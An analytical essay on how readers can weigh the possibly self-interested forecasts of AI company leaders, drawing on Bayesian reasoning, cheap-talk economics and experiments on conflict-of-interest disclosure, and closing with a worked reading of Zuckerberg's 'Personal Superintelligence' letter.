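*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* gives the example of a supposed connection between Australians and Zulus. If many people turn out to have believed in the connection for religious reasons, their belief is no longer much evidence for it. Discounting their belief removes support for the connection, but doesn't make it less likely than it was before anyone asserted it.

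A familiar picture would count against the claim if companies were most reassuring when they had something to hide. For example, if authors depicted a familiar society 60% of the time when the claim is true and every time when it is false, the ratio would be 0.6, and a familiar essay would lower belief to about 20%. But the reader would need evidence that authors behave this way, and a motive to reassure people isn't enough. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* when the public was worried, but nobody has shown that he privately expected more upheaval than usual.

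### Five essays that agree

Now suppose the reader reads four more essays by different authors from the mixed group, and all five depict a familiar society. If the authors' motives are independent of one another, the ratios multiply. Five factors of 1.35 make about 4.5, which raises belief to 66%, slightly higher than after a single essay by an author known to be sincere.

But the writers' motives may not be independent. At the other extreme, there is a 60% chance that all five are strategic and a 40% chance that all five are sincere. The chance of five familiar essays is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8⁵ = 0.731 if the claim is true, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2⁵ = 0.600 if it is false. The ratio is 1.22, which raises belief to only 34%, less than the 37% from one essay alone.

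| Familiar essays in a row | Belief if motives are independent | Belief if motives are shared | Chance that all are strategic, if motives are shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 37% | 87% |
| 3 | 51% | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 66% | 34% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 31% | 98% |

More agreement makes the reader less confident because sincere authors would sometimes disagree. Even if society will stay recognizable, each sincere author has a 20% chance of expecting otherwise, so all five would depict a familiar society only about a third of the time. Authors with a shared motive would do so every time. Each further familiar essay therefore makes the shared motive more likely, and after the second essay this outweighs the support it adds for the claim. The reader's confidence then falls back towards 30% but never below it.

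Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also allowed for a small chance of a biased line-up, for example one where only the suspect matches the description. Each witness in a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and half of suspects are guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make a court 95% sure of guilt. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

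Gunn and colleagues suggest that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, understood something similar. It acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, but they show that the rule makes statistical sense if the proceedings are occasionally biased. They admit that their model can't give exact figures for a real court, because judges talk to each other.

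When witnesses make their mistakes independently, however, a second witness who confirms the first gives us reason to believe each of them more (*A defense of Columbo*, 2010). For the essays, the chance that the first author is sincere is 20% after their own essay. After four others agree, it rises to 27% if motives are independent but falls to 6% if they are shared.

A single dissenter can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose four essays depict a familiar society and the fifth doesn't. If the authors share motives, the fifth essay proves that none of them is strategic, so the other four count as honest forecasts and belief in the claim rises to 96%. If their motives are independent, the fifth essay is strong evidence against the claim, the other four are weak evidence for it, and belief falls to 26%. The essays are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reader's judgement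 about how the authors' motives are connected.

Writers on transformative AI probably fall between the two extremes. They work for different organisations and sell different things, if they sell anything, but nearly all of them want officials to take them seriously. That could be one reason they all keep elections in their essays. Their essays could also be similar without coordination or a shared motive. If they all build their stories by choosing the most likely next event, they will all leave out the same surprises. The 96% is too high for real authors in any case, since even honest forecasters read one another's work and tend to make the same mistakes.

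### Cheap talk

The strategic authors in these examples ignore everything they know about the future. Most real authors with a motive probably want readers to believe something only somewhat different from the truth. Economists study such cases as "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, that commit nobody to anything and that can't be verified. Much of what people write about family life in 2040 fits that description.

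*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener who knows that their interests differ. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as the two sides' interests become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

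Lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), *Cheap Talk*, contain a version of the model that is easy to try with numbers. Suppose an author knows how familiar society will be on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The reader wants an accurate estimate, and the author wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact figures can't stay credible, because an author who knew the value was 0.5 would write 0.6, readers would learn to subtract 0.1, and the author would then write 0.7.

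Two rough categories can stay credible, though. The author writes "mostly unfamiliar" if the value is below 0.3 and "mostly familiar" if it is above, and the reader assumes the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the author knows that the value is 0.2 and wants the reader to believe 0.3. The author honestly writes "mostly unfamiliar", because the resulting estimate of 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 that "mostly familiar" would produce. The boundary lies at 0.3 because an author who knows that the value is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, and the two categories miss it by the same amount.

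If the author wanted to mislead the reader by only 0.05, three categories could stay credible. At 0.25 or more, not even two could, so the author conveys nothing. An author who always wants society to sound as familiar as possible also conveys nothing, like the strategic authors with a ratio of 1. A reader who suspects a mild bias can therefore trust an author's rough claims further than precise ones. For example, the author may be believable when they write that most adults will still work, but not that 70% will.

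Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows how biased the speaker is, but readers of essays about AI usually don't. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed an adviser who either shares a policymaker's aims or wants the same decision whatever the facts are. If neither kind of adviser has a reputation to protect, the good one reports honestly and the biased one always gives the same advice, so advice that goes against the bias proves that the adviser is honest. This is the same situation as the mixed group, and with a 40% chance of a good adviser who is right 80% of the time, Morris's formula gives the same 0.92 and 0.68.

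Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, reached a similar result for financial analysts, who may gain if investors buy a share. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly convey bad news about a company but never good news, because investors can't tell their praise from that of analysts who praise everything.

Morris then showed how this can go wrong when advisers expect to be consulted again. An honest adviser may hold back correct advice because it sounds biased, so that people will keep listening. He gives the example of a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to look soft on communism. If advisers care enough about their reputations, the policymaker learns nothing. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* reports an experiment that found some of this behaviour.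 When listeners couldn't tell whether an expert was biased towards one option, unbiased experts tended to recommend the other.

Amodei's worry about sounding like a propagandist is a pressure of this kind. An honest author who expects a familiar future might describe a stranger one to avoid sounding like a salesman. Suppose sincere authors in the mixed group do this a quarter of the time. A statement against interest is then weaker evidence, because the author may have made it to prove their honesty. An unfamiliar essay lowers belief in a familiar future from 30% to 17% instead of 10%, and a familiar one raises it to 35% instead of 37%.

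### What the calculation leaves out

A reader can only estimate the share of authors who are sincere. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, which still averages 40%. After one familiar essay, this gives the same 37% belief as a known share of 40% does. But five familiar essays now raise belief to only 47% instead of 66%, even if the authors' motives are independent given the share. Five familiar essays are much more likely if hardly anyone is sincere, so they are also evidence that the share is 10%. Uncertainty about the share therefore weakens the evidence from agreement in much the same way as a shared motive does.

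The examples also assume that every strategic author wants to depict a familiar society, but AI companies also have reasons to promise upheaval. If 40% of authors are sincere, 40% always depict a familiar society and 20% always depict an unfamiliar one, then an essay depicting an unfamiliar society lowers belief only to 19%, because its author may have depicted one regardless of what they believed. An essay depicting a familiar society becomes slightly more informative and raises belief to 39%.

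Essays by authors with opposite motives are more informative if the reader knows each author's motive. Suppose one author is either sincere or always depicts a familiar society, and another is either sincere or always depicts an unfamiliar one, each with a 40% chance of being sincere. If both depict a familiar society, the first essay has a likelihood ratio of 1.35. The second has a ratio of 4 because it goes against its author's possible interest. Together they raise belief to 70%. Two such essays are therefore stronger evidence than five by authors who all lean toward depicting a familiar society.

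The most important thing the calculation omits is the essays' arguments, which readers can judge without trusting anybody. Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's essays, explains this with the example of a slippery pavement. If a sprinkler usually runs at night, darkness is evidence that the pavement is slippery, but once you know whether the sprinkler is on, the time of day adds nothing. Similarly, an author's motive matters less once a reader can assess the argument directly.

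A strategic author can always describe a familiar society but can't always find a good argument that it will last. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* therefore advises readers to ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than they would have expected. Suppose strategic authors find a convincing argument half the time if the society will last and a quarter of the time if it won't. A reader who starts out 30% confident that it will last should then move to 46% after a convincing argument and to 22% after an unconvincing one. The drop to 22% is justified by the weakness of the argument, not by the author's motive.

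Readers can check facts in the same way, but they must also consider how the author selected them. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If they reported every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. If they would have picked any three heads at random, provided there were that many, it is about 59%. Readers face a similar problem when an author truthfully names three parts of life that will survive.

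The same essay warns against using this as an excuse to ignore inconvenient arguments. A reader who already knows the case for the other side has no reason to suppose that the author is hiding more of it, and should give the facts their ordinary weight. But this applies only when the author has given facts or arguments. Amodei offers few of either on whether elections will survive, so the reader has little more than his word on that question.

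## How well readers discount, and how to read a given text

Readers who know that an author has a motive still have to correct for it by the right amount. Studies of investors and of people playing guessing games suggest that most people correct too little, even after a clear warning.

### Small and large investors

Stock analysts rate shares on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and they often gain if investors buy. Their firms earn commissions when clients trade, and anyone can act on advice to buy, while advice to sell mostly concerns people who already own the share. The pressure to recommend buying is greatest on affiliated analysts, whose bank also earns fees from selling the company's new shares.

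Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched about 174,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 with trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They assumed that trades under $20,000 came mostly from individuals and trades over $50,000 mostly from institutions. Fewer than 5% of the recommendations were to sell. When the analyst was unaffiliated, the two groups reacted as follows:

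| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |
| Sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors in effect moved each rating down one level, and they discounted favourable ratings from affiliated analysts further. Small investors took the ratings literally and were just as keen on shares that affiliated analysts recommended. Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' ratings literally did 17.8% worse than the market, while one that followed unaffiliated analysts' ratings did 4.5% worse.

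Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. But anyone who follows recommendations can notice that almost none are to sell, which is a reason to discount them all. Large investors may also have reacted less partly because they had other information, so the difference between the groups can't be attributed to scepticism alone.

Even the large investors still bought after a "strong buy", and they treated a lukewarm rating from a habitual enthusiast as bad news. A reader could treat Altman's remark about whole classes of jobs going away the same way, since a concession from an optimist may understate what he expects. It is hard to know by how much, because investors can compare thousands of old ratings with what the shares did next, but nobody has a similar record for executives' descriptions of life after transformative AI.

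### When a warning makes things worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full design. In the experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases a note in large bold type told the estimator about this incentive.

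| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice, or felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

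The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess of estimators who knew of the conflict was almost exactly right. Individually they did worse, because their guesses were more scattered. Students generally undervalued the coins, and some of the exaggeration happened to cancel that out. Cain acknowledges that this weakens the experiment, since discounting the advice could take an estimator further from the truth. The researchers therefore ran later studies with house prices, which people judge better. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) again found that disclosure backfires when people discount too little. Seeing biased and unbiased advice side by side helped them discount more.

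Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the experiment online, using photographs of jars and the average advice from the original. He measured errors against what well-informed advisers with no conflict had believed. People were off by $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and $6.49 with the more biased advice that came with a disclosure. Because he reused advice that was already exaggerated, his results confirm that readers fail to undo the exaggeration, but not that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate.

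A number can also influence people who know that its source is trying to mislead them. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were warned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the figures. A reader who has pictured a family by a lake in 2035 may find that picture equally hard to put aside, though the experiment tested only numbers.

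These results don't mean that disclosure always fails. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically clear. An AI executive may have come to believe the claims that are useful to make, in which case readers who look for deliberate lying won't find it.

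Competition between advisers might help too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy study advisers in a coin-jar experiment who care about their reputations, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But among real analysts, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that recommendations from affiliated analysts were more inflated for shares that more analysts covered. Essays about the 2030s seem closer to the analysts' case, because readers can't find out who was right in time to switch to other writers.

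None of these experiments used statements by AI companies. Readers of an essay have no jar to estimate and no money at stake, and many already distrust the people who run those companies. These readers may discount what they read more than the students did, or discount the wrong sentences.

### What an author leaves out

Sometimes silence is evidence. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5, can prove it at no cost, and wants buyers to think it is as high as possible. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 will prove it too. The same applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981. It implies that a rational buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

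Real people are less skeptical than that. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game. Players with good information disclosed it and those with bad information tended to keep quiet, but many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. In *Strategic disclosure of risky prospects* (2005), sellers revealed one of a gamble's two possible outcomes. Buyers offered less when they knew that the seller had chosen which outcome to reveal, but they still paid more, relative to the gamble's value, after seeing the better outcome than after seeing the worse one. An author who describes only the future where everything goes right makes a similar choice to a seller who reveals the better outcome.

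People are also less suspicious when suspicion would lead to an unwelcome conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran an online experiment with 464 people, mostly students in Berlin. A sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and had to tell the truth about it, but could be vague, for instance by saying it was 1, 2 or 3. The number was some receivers' own rank in an intelligence test, and a meaningless rank for others. Receivers were worse at drawing the suspicious conclusion when it meant that they had ranked low. When it was flattering, they were no more suspicious than receivers with a meaningless rank. Most people would like to believe that their children will have work and a vote, so they may be least suspicious when a writer leaves out these subjects, which matter most to them.

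When a depiction never mentions politics, how much a reader can infer from the silence depends on how likely the author was to raise the subject. The theory doesn't imply that the author expects dictatorship, because the author can't prove anything about elections in 2040 and may have no opinion about them. Suppose a reader gives elected government a 30% chance of surviving. Suppose also that someone writing a long essay about society would mention elections 40% of the time when expecting them to survive and 10% of the time otherwise. Silence is then more likely from a writer who doesn't expect elections to survive (90%) than from one who does (60%), so the reader's estimate falls from 30% to 22%. A commercial for a recipe assistant would hardly ever mention elections, whatever its makers expected, so its silence leaves the estimate at 30%.

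Silence is therefore not a sign that an author is hiding something when the author doesn't know the answer, has no room for it, or announced a narrower subject at the start. A company's silence about its own plans, such as who can change an AI system's instructions or how it will make money from the system, is stronger evidence of hiding something because the company knows the answer and can often prove it easily. This is much closer to the situation Grossman and Milgrom had in mind.

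### A procedure

A reader can use these findings by leaving the author's motive until near the end:

1. List the held-fixed assumptions about government, work and income, family, pastimes and who makes the big decisions.
2. Mark each one as argued, asserted or unmentioned.
3. Set aside sentences that would be true of any future with people in it, like Altman's about swimming in lakes.
4. Find out what the author told another audience about the same subject and period.
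5. Judge the arguments as if a stranger had made them.
6. Discount only what is left, which is the claims that rest on the author's word. Stop at the belief you held before reading, unless an omission was one the author had reason to fill.

The fourth step has worked on security analysts. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) compared recommendations and earnings forecasts that the same analyst issued at the same time. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be so in both, while one who is trying to get small investors to buy will inflate the recommendation, which they follow, but has less reason to inflate the forecast. Writers on AI seldom produce two statements that are so easy to compare, but many address both the public and investors.

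### Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg published a short letter with this title on 30 July 2025, the day Meta reported its quarterly results. He writes that superintelligence is in sight, and that Meta wants to give everyone a personal one that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with others in the industry, who in his account want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Much of what he carries over from the present is easy to miss:

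| Held-fixed assumption | Status | What Zuckerberg offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States and elections continue | Unmentioned | A "free society" appears as a goal |
| People support themselves | Asserted | He rejects the dole but names no other income |
| People choose their own pursuits | Argued | Technology has freed most people from farming |
| Families stay as they are | Unmentioned | He mentions friends |
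| People spend time creating and connecting | Argued | He extends a trend away from productivity software |
| People direct powerful AI | Asserted | Each person's AI will serve that person's goals |

The third step removes some of the warmest lines. For example, Zuckerberg hopes that a personal superintelligence will help you be a better friend and become the person you want to be, but people could hope for that under any government, with or without a job.

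His remarks to other audiences help most with the question of work. In May 2025 he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that businesses would eventually only have to give Meta an objective and connect a bank account, and Meta's AI would produce and target the advertisements, which people do now. In January 2026 he told investors that single talented employees at Meta were starting to complete projects that used to need big teams. Neither remark contradicts the letter, since someone who can do a whole team's work has gained power. But he doesn't mention the rest of the team in the letter, where he describes replacing people as something other companies want to do. The comparison is imperfect, because he was describing advertising and his own staff rather than society in the 2030s.

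A reader can then check the arguments. Zuckerberg points out that 200 years ago about 90% of people were farmers, and that as machines took over that work, people turned to science, culture and one another. This is a real argument, and anyone can check the history. But as Amodei saw in the same history, AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Giving everyone a personal superintelligence doesn't solve this problem, because employers would have one too, and a firm whose AI keeps the books has little reason to hire a bookkeeper, even one with a brilliant assistant. The argument does support the idea that people with enough money would find things to do, but it doesn't show where they would get the money.

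Zuckerberg has a better argument about power. A world in which billions of people each direct a capable AI seems harder for one group to dominate than a world with a single central system. This argument deserves weight even though it suits Meta, but it depends on whether users really direct their systems. Zuckerberg writes that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases as open source, meaning in a form that others can run and modify themselves. That may be sensible, given the safety risks he mentions. However, the most powerful systems might then run on Meta's computers under Meta's rules, which would give the company final control over them.

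The only support for the remaining claims, that people will support themselves and that their AI will serve their goals, is Zuckerberg's word. Meta has an interest in both claims, because it sells to people who have money to spend and who trust its products. A reader who thinks Zuckerberg would have made these claims whatever he expected has no reason to change their earlier view of either question, though he could easily be right about either.

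Zuckerberg's failure to mention advertising deserves less charity. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and in the letter he imagines glasses that see and hear what their owner does all day. On the same day, he told investors that AI had improved Meta's advertising system. Meta knew how it made money and could have said whether a personal superintelligence would make money the same way, so a suspicious reader had grounds to expect that it would. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see, though not at first in every country. This fits the suspicious reading but doesn't show that the assistant will steer its owner towards advertisers.

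### Dismissing an argument because its author gains

A reader who has learned to look for motives can easily overdo it. Zuckerberg argues that glasses will become people's main computers because an assistant that shares its owner's surroundings can give better help. Someone who rejects this argument because Meta sells such glasses has learned nothing about whether the help would be better, and would presumably have considered the same argument from someone with no stake in Meta. A quick test is to imagine that someone else wrote it. Zuckerberg and Narayanan both hope that people will keep control of AI, and a reader who finds Narayanan's reasons persuasive can't consistently dismiss the same reasons when they come from Meta.

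Ignoring a biased adviser can also lead to larger errors than listening. Robertson asked some people to value the coins without advice, and they missed the true value by $11.65 on average. In the original experiment, students who received advice from someone they knew was paid to mislead them missed by $6.69. The two groups saw the coins under different conditions, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the advisers had useful information because they had held the jars. Robertson also found that disclosing a conflict of interest may hurt people in the many cases where the adviser gives sound advice anyway.

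The heads of AI companies also have some evidence that readers lack. They see unreleased models and know what their customers are buying, so they can teach readers something about how fast the technology is moving. They have no such advantage in predicting whether people will still vote or live in families, so a reader loses much less by setting aside their opinion on that.
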